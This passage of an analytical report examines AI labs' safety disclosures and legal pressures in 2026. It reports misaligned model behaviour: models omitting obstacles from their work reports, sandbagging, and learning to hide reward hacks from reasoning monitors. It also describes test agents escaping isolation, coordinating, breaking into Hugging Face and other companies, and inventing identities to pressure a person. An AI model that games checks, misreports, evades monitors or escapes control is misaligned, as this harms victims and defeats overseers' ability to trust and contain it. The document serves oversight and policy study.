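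OpenAI published its next card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November, the day after California sued the company. OpenAI had strong legal reasons to say little, but it still disclosed unfavourable results, which Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists. Both new models were more likely than the earlier Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Their resistance to jailbreaks had worsened in testing, and OpenAI had adjusted what they would refuse. The new Astra was also better at evading monitors in some tests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that it was the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for improving AI.

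OpenAI must have written most of that card before the lawsuit, but it had been answering subpoenas for months, and its lawyers knew attorneys general read its publications closely. OpenAI still published the weakness against jailbreaks, which affected a product customers could use that day.

### Google's account of its own training error

In October, Google made a different sort of admission, about how it had penalised reward hacking in one training run. Reward hacking is when a model earns a good grade in training by taking a shortcut, such as tampering with the checks on its code instead of fixing the code. Engineers penalise this, but Google had accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking shortcuts, or by continuing to take them without mentioning them in its reasoning.

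The model mostly learned to hack without mentioning it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described this on the day of Argon's wider release, and Cheng quotes the figures from the longer report. Words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% at the start of the run to about 36.4% at the end. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the error, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

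Anyone who monitors models needs to know this, because an engineer who read only the written reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. But Google risked little by publishing it. The run was small and not part of any product, nobody had been hurt, and the result supports Google's existing rule against penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The attorneys general had also concentrated on OpenAI, so Google faced general legal pressure more than a direct threat when it published.

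Publishing the passage still carried some legal risk, because Google could no longer plead ignorance if it made the same error with a model it sold. A lab that published only what its criminal lawyers approved would have left the passage out, since hardly anyone outside the company could have discovered the run. The case is therefore evidence against the fear that labs will go silent, though weaker evidence than OpenAI's admissions about a model already on sale.

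### Which explanations fit

Haste, secrecy and fear of prosecution should affect a model card in different ways. A hurried lab would publish the card late but in full. A lab protecting its methods would give the rating but leave out how it reached it. A lab afraid of prosecution would have no reason to publish late, but would cut the most damaging findings and the frankest language.

Haste best explains the delay for GPT-4o, whose card was three months late but complete. It may also explain Grok 4's delay, although six weeks is a long time to write up tests already run, and indifference would explain the delay too. Hurried labs now tend to publish their cards on time with small mistakes. In April 2026, the day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model. It also corrected several mislabelled figures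 in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 two days after publication.

Competition is the explanation labs have offered most openly. OpenAI cited it in 2023 for withholding technical details. It is also behind the clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework about rivals with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its promise to pause. But competition can also encourage disclosure, because a lab that sells to banks and hospitals may want a longer card than its rival's. Competition is therefore a good explanation for what labs keep secret about how they build models, but a weaker one for the increases and decreases in what they disclose about danger.

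The need to keep attack methods secret can explain why a lab redacts parts of a card, but not why it publishes no card at all, because a lab can publish a rating, a score and the evaluator's name without teaching anyone to break into a network.

New disclosure laws explain much of the recovery. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes how California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on labs to disclose how they manage risk so that officials can check. Google went from publishing a short model card late to publishing a long one on time, as one would expect under such a law. The law's effect on OpenAI and Anthropic is harder to see, since both were already publishing full cards for most of their leading models. For them, it probably does more to prevent releases without a card, like OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1, than to lengthen the cards they publish. The law also doesn't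 explain everything in the cards, because a lab could comply with much less detail than Anthropic gives about its biology tests. Labs also have more to report because models have become more dangerous.

By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI faced a criminal investigation, subpoenas and civil suits from state attorneys general, while Google faced nothing comparable over its tests. If legal danger made labs hide unfavourable results, OpenAI's cards should have become blander than Google's, but they didn't. This makes a large effect from the threats of 2026 unlikely, though the comparison involves only two companies, both subject to the same disclosure laws, and can't rule out that OpenAI would have published even more if nobody had sued it.

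But those threats were mostly civil, and they targeted concealing a weakness at least as much as knowing about it. That gave OpenAI a reason to disclose a weakness before an attorney general found it. If a statute made knowledge the main element of a crime, OpenAI's lawyers could advise it not to disclose.

In 2025 the law largely left labs alone, yet three of them published late or not at all. This weakens the argument, sometimes implied by critics of liability, that labs would be open if the law didn't interfere. Advocates of prosecution also can't treat these lapses as proof that a threat would do no harm, because a lab might hold back for commercial reasons in one year and legal reasons in the next. If a lab publishes a card with little detail in 2027, outsiders won't be able to blame the threat of prosecution on that basis alone. They would have to show that the lab had dropped the findings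 most useful to a prosecutor and kept the rest.

### Tests that leave no trace

Readers of a card can't see a new test that the lab planned and then dropped, though they can compare cards and notice when a named test disappears. But labs also retire tests for the good reason that models have started to pass them every time.

Even a gap that readers notice can be hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated safety audits, Mythos 5.2 seemed to recognise that it was being tested and to act on this, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), objects that the card did not give a usable estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed as a result. Readers cannot tell from the card whether Anthropic did not measure the effect, measured it badly and decided not to publish the result, or had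 a clear answer that it did not like.

Sometimes a result is missing because nobody has invented the test yet. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark did not exist. To outsiders, the missing result would look the same if Google had thought of the test and decided not to run it.

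Published scores have a similar problem. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests, and Mowshowitz worries that the model may have underperformed on purpose. The score would also be lower if OpenAI had put little effort into the testing. An outside evaluator with enough access could check by repeating the test, but someone who has only the card has to trust the lab's description of how hard it tried.

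Models that a lab keeps for itself are even harder for outsiders to track. Anthropic's August risk report covers a system identified only as "Model 2" and includes notes on how the company treats unreleased models. Most companies volunteer less about models they do not sell. Still, outsiders would need to know which model "Model 2" is before they could compare the report with a system card.

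## What labs did after their own tests broke into outside systems

In 2026, AI agents taking hacking tests for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computer systems. These incidents are the closest thing to an experiment on how labs respond to the risk of criminal charges, because the tests themselves caused the harm. The labs had to decide whether to keep running such tests and how much to admit about what went wrong.

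### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models, including a research model it did not plan to release, could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests without its usual safeguards to learn the most the models could do and design safeguards to match. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They looked for the answers to their test at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

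Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified itself as responsible five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a summary of it. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their own findings the same day. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, and that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The Washington Examiner, citing their findings, reported in *Roughly 700 OpenAI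 agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI's own chronology contains several entries that could be used against it in a criminal case. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

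The chronology would help a prosecutor argue that OpenAI had been reckless. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant. That is plausible, since the May observation and the June alert reached different people, but a jury might wonder why nobody had connected the two.

In its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report, it wrote "could have". "Should have" is close to the legal language of negligence. The difference may be an accident of drafting, but it suggests that lawyers did not control every word.

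### Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK institute

Two days after OpenAI identified itself, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. In the most serious, a model took credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the third, a research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

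All three tests used environments belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluator. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them with access. Anthropic reached two of the three victims before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic read those transcripts even though nobody outside was pressing it over these break-ins and the search could only produce evidence against it. A lab practising defensive ignorance would have left them unread. Anthropic published its findings a week after it started looking. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth incident, from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. This is the best evidence from 2026 that a lab will look for awkward facts about itself even when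 they might reveal a crime. Still, after OpenAI's announcement every lab could expect questions about its own tests, and Anthropic may have preferred to disclose the incidents before someone else did.

The press learned of Meta's incident from people who knew about it. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company during a test involving Irregular and changed that company's internal systems. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), Meta confirmed that its model had exploited a flaw in an outside service, and the company promised a report after its investigation.

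Google took the longest to disclose its break-ins. Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular, which says it told the relevant labs in late July. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Google had contacted the affected companies by then. *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (TechSpot, 2026) notes that Google did not name the companies or the version of Gemini involved. Google said that the break-ins did no damage and that Gemini had stopped each time it identified a target as real. Saying so in July would also have helped Google, so its silence is harder to explain as a legal tactic.

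The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident of its own on 4 August. One agent had invented online identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code. According to Scientific American, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 carried out most of the misconduct, and one running on GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple of the actions. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, as was standard in its hacking tests. It told GitHub, the platform they had misused, before publishing its report.

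The institute is a useful comparison because, as a British government body, it has no product to sell and little reason to fear American prosecutors. Anthropic had both commercial and legal concerns, yet it published an account of its own incidents five days earlier. Google, which had the same concerns, stayed quiet for about seven weeks.

### How officials used the disclosures

At the September hearing, Paul Ohm compared the reports to an indictment that would contain "the defendant's own confession of guilt", as Johnson quotes him. The comparison works partly because OpenAI published what its agents wrote as they worked. While planning to take data from Hugging Face, one agent wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." That note would be strong evidence of the knowledge that the federal hacking law requires if an employee, rather than an agent, had written it.

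On 3 August, thirteen days after OpenAI identified itself and before the full reports were out, a coalition of 15 states accused it of a "complete lack of oversight and transparency", according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). In a letter about Meta's incident the same month, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable and asked for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. Neither the states nor the senator asked labs to stop testing.

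California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit against OpenAI on 16 November after investigating the Hugging Face attack (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta is seeking penalties and court-ordered changes to how OpenAI works.

The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, which fits the chronology OpenAI had published in August. He also argues that OpenAI can't credibly claim to have been surprised, because it had been warning people about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

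One of Bonta's allegations conflicts with OpenAI's account. According to Bonta, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's chronology, its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July and it contacted Hugging Face the next day. Bonta's version makes the company's monitoring look worse, but in both versions the break-in was over before OpenAI realised its agents were involved.

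In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Fortune (2026) reported that, as of early September, OpenAI had publicly released details only of the attack on Hugging Face, though it had acknowledged that its agents had targeted other sites.

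If Bonta is right, OpenAI kept running tests and recording what went wrong, but told the public about only part of it. However, the complaint's total may include many cases in which an agent escaped the lab's control without touching anyone else's computer, for example by breaking a rule inside the lab's own network. Smalley reported that OpenAI responded to the suit by pointing to the two August reports. That is a fair answer about Hugging Face, but it doesn't account for the other incidents, because both reports are about that one attack.

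Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI concerns the university shooting, so it does not put the company's hacking tests at risk. But the state's civil suit from June does use the company's disclosures against it. The state's lawyers quote OpenAI's April 2025 statement about GPT-4o's tendency to flatter users, according to PPC Land. The Florida Attorney General also alleges that Sam Altman "personally directed" the company's safety policies. Other chief executives could respond by leaving those policies to someone else, which would be bad for testing even if the tests continued.

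### What changed in the tests

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. By 31 August it had restarted its own tests and those run by outside partners, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI began stopping runs of the test that led to the break-in on 19 July. It also paused part of the training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

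Neither OpenAI nor Google announced that it was permanently giving up any kind of test, and both still covered hacking in the reports they published with their new models that autumn.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What it paused | The test behind the break-in and some training | All hacking tests and higher-risk training |
| Isolation | Separate virtual machines behind two layers of network controls | Stronger isolation, with no internet access by default |
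| Monitoring | Automated review of reasoning and actions in tests where a capable model can use tools | An automated filter that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Added tests | A measure of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task | A trial in which the model tries to escape, before the main test begins |

*Changes the two labs described in August 2026. Some were still under way.*

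The new monitoring creates the kind of evidence that a lab afraid of prosecution would avoid. At OpenAI, the most severe alerts now go to safety and security staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work. Those staff then know about the danger, and the log records when they found out. OpenAI also plans to test the alignment of models it never releases, which will give it more records of bad behaviour that no outsider could have known about.

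Some of the changes could still limit what labs learn. A criminal using a model has the internet, so a model tested offline may look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic allows exceptions to offline testing, but only after working out with the evaluator whether they can reliably catch and stop a model that goes beyond its task. The filter that ends a run when a model probes its surroundings too aggressively could also stop the model before it fully shows the skill being tested.

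Removing impossible tasks from tests could cause a subtler loss. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm that a model can solve each challenge in principle, because agents that get stuck tend to look for a way around it. OpenAI's experience supports this. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. But a lab can also spot a jump in ability when a model solves a task that no earlier model could. If evaluators remove very hard tasks along with the impossible ones, they may notice the next jump later.

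These losses are small so far and come more from security engineering than from fear of prosecution. OpenAI had an urgent reason to improve its isolation regardless of the law, because its agents had also gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters.

### What the labs told the public afterwards

Anthropic became more critical of itself between July and August. In its first account, it wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. A month later, it blamed both operations and alignment. It named two alignment problems, including the models' willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task, and said it had described both in earlier system cards. That last statement would be useful to a prosecutor because it shows that Anthropic knew about the tendency before the tests went wrong. The company volunteered it after the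 letters to OpenAI and Meta had shown how officials would react.

OpenAI also published much more about Hugging Face in August than it had in July. It was less open about its agents' other actions. In June some of them had used a German wiki as a message board, and they kept posting while its administrator tried to delete their pages. When this came out in September, OpenAI called it misalignment. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because that attack had affected the security of OpenAI and others. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI also argued that it had already disclosed similar cases and that the industry had no standard for reporting them. Two days later, news came that outside researchers had found signs of the agents on a dozen more websites.

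OpenAI's distinction has some merit, because models misbehave in training all the time and nobody would read a bulletin about each case. But the wiki's administrator had to clean up after someone else's experiment, and because of the category OpenAI chose, the public heard about it from others. A lab worried about prosecution could use the same category to avoid disclosing almost anything short of a break-in.

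Labs kept running hacking tests in the second half of 2026. They wrote at length about incidents that outsiders already knew about but much less about the rest, with Anthropic as the main exception. Fear of legal trouble could explain this, since Google was deciding what to say about Gemini in the same weeks that state officials were demanding answers from OpenAI. But embarrassment explains it about as well, and Google had also been slow to publish in 2025, when nobody was threatening to prosecute it.

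The threat of charges was also weak. Hugging Face and reporters forced several of the disclosures, so the labs involved could choose only how much to say. No charges followed, and the FBI director's remarks in September suggested that charges were unlikely. California sued months after OpenAI and Anthropic had redesigned their tests. When the two labs made most of these decisions, in July and August, their executives had reason to expect subpoenas and bad publicity, but not prison. Their behaviour is good evidence that labs will keep testing under that sort of pressure, but little evidence of what an executive would do after seeing a colleague at another lab charged.

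### Deterring careless tests

Supporters of liability can reply that they want to deter tests like these. A hacking test that breaks into a real company has victims, and the public benefits if fear of charges makes a lab first check that the test is isolated from outside systems. The reply is good as long as the penalty depends on how the lab ran the test, not on what the lab learned.

In the worked example, the test and the fix cost the lab $2.5 million on average when there is no penalty for knowledge. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a badly isolated test has a 1% chance of breaking into another company, and that the lab would then pay $100 million. That raises the expected cost by $1 million, to $3.5 million. If spending $300,000 on better isolation cuts the chance to 0.1%, the total falls to $2.9 million, so the lab pays for the isolation.

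The penalty makes testing $400,000 more expensive for the lab than it was when carelessness went unpunished. Labs might drop a few tests with small benefits. But the penalty for harm after a positive test added $2 million, five times as much. If the $100 million matches the damage a break-in does, the public still gains $5.1 million on average from the well-isolated test, compared with $10 million in expected harm if nobody tests or fixes anything.

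It can be hard to tell a careless test from an unlucky one. The tests involving Irregular look careless, because the environment was open to the internet and a check beforehand could have found this. Anthropic listed checks that it and Irregular could have made. OpenAI's case is more mixed. Its agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in an environment the company had tested, but its staff had also seen warnings and let the work continue. A rule that punished labs for ignoring warnings would cover that conduct without punishing bad luck. Staff might then stop a run at every doubtful alert, which would slow testing, though OpenAI's 30-minute rule already requires something close to that.

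A rule that punished every escape would discourage testing much more. The most capable models are the hardest to contain and the ones whose abilities the public most needs labs to measure, but a lab could reduce its legal risk by testing them less.

In California's complaint, Bonta mostly objects to a flawed test environment and poor oversight. But he also complains that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards while training and experimenting on its models. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute all reduce or remove safeguards for hacking tests. If the court orders better isolation and closer monitoring, OpenAI can keep running these tests and learn just as much about its models, but an order to leave the safeguards on would force it to stop measuring what the models can do without them.

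## What Meta did when its internal research became evidence

Meta's record is a good place to check whether technology companies study less when they fear their own findings. Meta has had five years to adjust to outsiders using its internal research against it, while AI labs had faced legal pressure over their tests for only a few months by the end of 2026. The company owns Facebook and Instagram, makes virtual-reality (VR) headsets and also builds frontier AI models.

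### After the 2021 leak

In autumn 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave Congress and journalists unpublished internal studies. Some linked Instagram to poor body image and self-harm among teenagers.

Two researchers who worked at Meta at the time told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 how the company had reacted. Sattizahn (2025) says in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* that Meta locked down the internal groups where staff shared findings and told researchers how to write reports to limit the company's risk. Savage (2025) describes the same crackdown in *Statement of Cayce Savage* and says the company's stated reason was to protect researchers from becoming part of any future leak.

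Any company might restrict access after a leak, but doing so makes it harder for staff to act on what their colleagues know. Sattizahn says Meta's law-enforcement team looked into the use of its camera glasses in the New Orleans terrorist attack of New Year 2025, and that internal rules stopped the team from telling the glasses' designers what it had found.

But Meta added research staff in at least one area. In 2022, after the leak, it assigned Savage to find out whether children were safe in its VR software. Savage was the first researcher given that task, though Meta had bought its VR business in 2014. Neither statement gives figures for Meta's research staff as a whole. Savage describes being hired to study a danger and then told which parts of it not to study.

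### The instructions the researchers describe

Savage and Sattizahn say Meta gave them a legal partner who reviewed their work. Sattizahn says researchers studying sensitive subjects had to submit plans, data and reports for approval at every stage. In a letter released by Senator Blackburn's office (2025), ten senators from both parties cite documents from six whistleblowers that call this procedure the "Social Issues Protocol". The protocol required extra advance review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying.

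In a survey, Sattizahn found that 44% of VR users had experienced some kind of harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. The harm had caused anxiety or stress for 47% of the women and 23% of the men. Sattizahn alleges that Meta removed the questions about psychological and emotional harm from later research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know.

Sattizahn also says Meta demanded reports that presented the harm as an industry-wide problem. When research in Germany found that adults were asking under-age users for sex acts and nude photographs, Meta allegedly told Sattizahn to erase the evidence. Savage says the company forbade research into the kinds of harm children encountered in VR. According to the senators, researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image.

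The whistleblowers allege that Meta did some version of all four things a lab might do if it feared prosecution.

| Response | What the researchers allege at Meta | What an AI lab might do |
|---|---|---|
| Test less | Dropped questions about emotional harm and refused a study of under-age users | Leave the most worrying tasks out of a biology test |
| Write less down | Destroyed recordings and notes, and softened reports | Delete the transcripts of a hacking test |
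| Publish less | Described Meta's own problem as the industry's | Describe a model's weakness as common to all models |
| Send the work elsewhere | Had contractors hold reports of harm, so that Meta could say it did not know | Ask an evaluator for a pass or fail without the details |

The refused study of under-age users is the closest match to defensive ignorance, because knowing about these users would have triggered legal duties. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act forbids companies to knowingly collect personal data from a child under 13 without meeting conditions such as parental consent. Savage says that Meta would have had to remove the children it knew about, and so lose active users. In 2023 Meta said it had no record of large numbers of under-age children on its headsets. Savage says this was true only because Meta had avoided gathering the data. The senators report that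 when Meta's lawyers refused research proposals, they cited the company's wish to avoid "actual knowledge" of children on its platforms.

A company can also have a more innocent reason for not knowing its users' ages, because the law protects their privacy. The judge in a later New Mexico case found that the same law limits the data Meta can use to train software to recognise its youngest users.

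### Meta's denial, and the studies that continued

Meta rejected the allegations. A spokesperson told reporters in September 2025 that the whistleblowers had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative, and that the company had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues, including young people's safety, in its VR division since the start of 2022. That figure is compatible with most of what Sattizahn describes, because it doesn't include the proposals that lawyers refused or the questions they removed from the studies they approved.

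Court records show that Meta was still studying teenagers on its main apps, and recording unwelcome findings, nearly two years after the leak. Judge Bryan Biedscheid's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (First Judicial District Court, 2026) cites an internal presentation from August 2022 which reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use. Another, from June 2023, reported that teenagers had worse experiences than adults on measures of safety and abuse.

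Meta's research continued despite the legal danger. If the whistleblowers are right, though, the danger changed which questions researchers could ask, and the restrictions tightened over time. Savage doubts that Meta would have allowed reports from the first half of 2022 to come out a year later. The surviving studies also had more commercial use. Data on how long teenagers spend on Instagram, and at what hours, is useful to a company that sells advertising, whereas a count of children propositioned in VR mainly helps children and anyone who sues on their behalf.

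It is harder to say how much of this came from fear of the courts. New Mexico sued in December 2023, after Savage had left and after most of the events that Sattizahn dates. The lawyers reportedly gave both regulation and reputation as reasons, and Savage says they worried about how reports would look if made public. Fear of bad press alone might have led Meta to act in much the same way.

### The studies in court

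The New Mexico trial began in February 2026. Jurors examined a large collection of Meta's internal correspondence and reports, according to PBS. MLex reported that the state's lawyers contrasted Meta's public assurances about teenagers' safety with its own research, much of which it had kept secret. A former researcher testified that Meta knew from internal studies that teenagers were more likely to see inappropriate content on Instagram but spent too little on fixing the problem (Yuan 2026, *Meta research showed harms to teens, former researcher says*).

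Staff discussions about research can do a company as much damage as the findings. Tech Policy Press describes a 2017 exchange about a study of excessive use, which found that 1.3% of Americans in the sample spent at least 30 hours a week on Instagram. Adam Mosseri, who now runs the app, wrote that this sounded like a lot. The researcher replied that it was a judgement call whether the group was big enough to justify a response. Years later, one of the state's expert witnesses used the exchange to show how little Meta had cared. Companies need their staff to have discussions like this, and AI labs have them whenever a model scores close to a danger threshold.

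On 24 March the jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In August Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were also a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment.

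Meta would probably have done better on the consumer claims in New Mexico if it had never run the studies, since the state would have had less to contrast with the company's assurances. But the judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 who used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if somebody had. The penalty therefore rose with the number of teenagers Meta had left uninformed. Publishing the research could also have reduced the penalty, though Meta would have lost some users.

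Not knowing about the harm would have helped Meta less on the nuisance claim. New Mexico's nuisance statute is part of its criminal code, although the state enforced it here through a civil suit, and it covers only people who create a nuisance knowingly. Meta's internal documents helped prove that it had done so. But Biedscheid also found a nuisance under the older common law, which does not require knowledge. In finding that social media harms teenagers, he relied heavily on outside evidence, which would have existed even if Meta had closed its research department. It included testimony from schools and an expert's analysis of a state health survey. The expert estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts disputed that the science could show this.

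Biedscheid was least patient when Meta expressed surprise that teenagers and others were not using its AI chatbots as it had intended. He answered that people could be expected to misuse a chatbot, out of malice or mischief. He ordered Meta to stop under-18s in New Mexico from having romantic or sexual exchanges with its chatbots. An AI lab that had never tested for a common kind of misuse could expect a similar response from a court.

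Meta settled a larger case before a jury could decide it. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four states took the company to trial in California in August, and that in less than ten days it agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 52 attorneys general. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (Ruwitch, 2026) says the states had accused it of hiding risks it knew about and of collecting data about children under 13. If Meta had avoided counting those children to stay out of court, the states sued over them anyway.

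Meta appealed the Los Angeles verdict in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026) and had said in March that it would appeal the New Mexico verdict (TheWrap, *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*, 2026). No decision on either appeal was public by early December. A reversal could reduce what Meta owes, but its lawyers have already seen how a jury responds to a research presentation.

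Commentators drew different lessons from the verdicts. One told Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) that companies would reassess their safety and start "making sure they understand the platform", which would mean more research. But Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs won through discovery, in which a company must hand over internal documents, and applies the same reasoning to a suit against OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, likewise expects records of warnings and tests to shape verdicts against AI companies. A cautious lawyer could read either piece as a reason to create fewer documents. It is too soon to know which advice companies have followed, because outsiders would not yet know about any studies cancelled in the spring of 2026.

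### How far the case carries over to AI labs

Meta sold headsets for eight years without knowing whether children were safe using them. Sattizahn says that, to increase use of the app, its leaders decided to let children and adults play together across phones, computers and headsets without any safety research. An AI lab would find it harder to skip testing, because it needs many of its tests to build and sell the model. Its lawyers could not block all hacking research as easily as Meta's lawyers allegedly blocked Savage's research.

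A study of whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen would be easier to block. Like a study of what happens to children in VR, it isn't needed to ship the product, and its result could become the main evidence in a trial. If Meta's experience carries over to AI labs at all, it should apply to this kind of study.

The Meta cases were also civil, and the company paid. Savage puts Meta's value at almost two trillion dollars, so even the full $17.1 billion is less than 1% of it. Yet the risk of civil liability was apparently enough for lawyers to start removing questions from surveys. The threat of prison would give an executive a stronger reason to want them removed. But an order to erase recordings could itself be a crime, and it works only if everyone who received it keeps quiet, which six people at Meta did not do.

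A legal duty to test would stop lawyers from simply refusing a proposed test, but they could still shape it, as Meta's allegedly did with the VR surveys. Biedscheid's order shows how hard such a duty is to write. Meta must report how often it detects new images of child sexual abuse and improve that rate by at least 5% over five years. The order forces Meta to measure something it might prefer not to, but a lower first figure would make the target easier to meet.

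Biedscheid refused to appoint a monitor because the state had been too vague about what the monitor would check, but he ordered Meta to keep its data programmes for outside researchers open. University review boards, not Meta, will decide who is qualified to use them and which studies are worth doing.

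## Whether government testers and outside evaluators would keep the work going

A lab that feared prosecution could cancel its own tests, much as Meta's lawyers allegedly blocked some of the company's research. But government bodies in the United States and Britain and private evaluators such as METR also test many frontier models before release. Most of them need access from the lab, which could withdraw it for the same reason. Some governments have passed laws about testing, but most of these laws let the lab decide which tests to run.

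### Testing by agreement

The main US government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with CAISI since August 2024, and it has renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. Neither announcement mentioned Meta.

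CAISI tests models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some on models that were still unreleased. Labs often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from other parts of the government can take part.

No law requires a lab to sign one of these agreements or to keep it. A lab worried about prosecution might hesitate to give federal officials a model without safeguards, because the Justice Department is part of the same government. But leaving would also carry legal risk, because a jury might be reluctant to convict a company for releasing a model that federal experts had examined first, and less reluctant if the company had ended those examinations. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Labs cannot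 put classified findings in system cards, so CAISI could keep testing while the public learned less.

In June President Trump added a review process through Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to submit unreleased frontier models to the government up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Liu (2026) notes in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* that the order forbids mandatory licensing and that companies face no legal punishment for ignoring the order.

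The UK AI Security Institute also relies on agreements, since it has no statutory power to make labs hand over a model. OpenAI and Anthropic included its work in their autumn system cards, even though one of the institute's tests had gone wrong in July.

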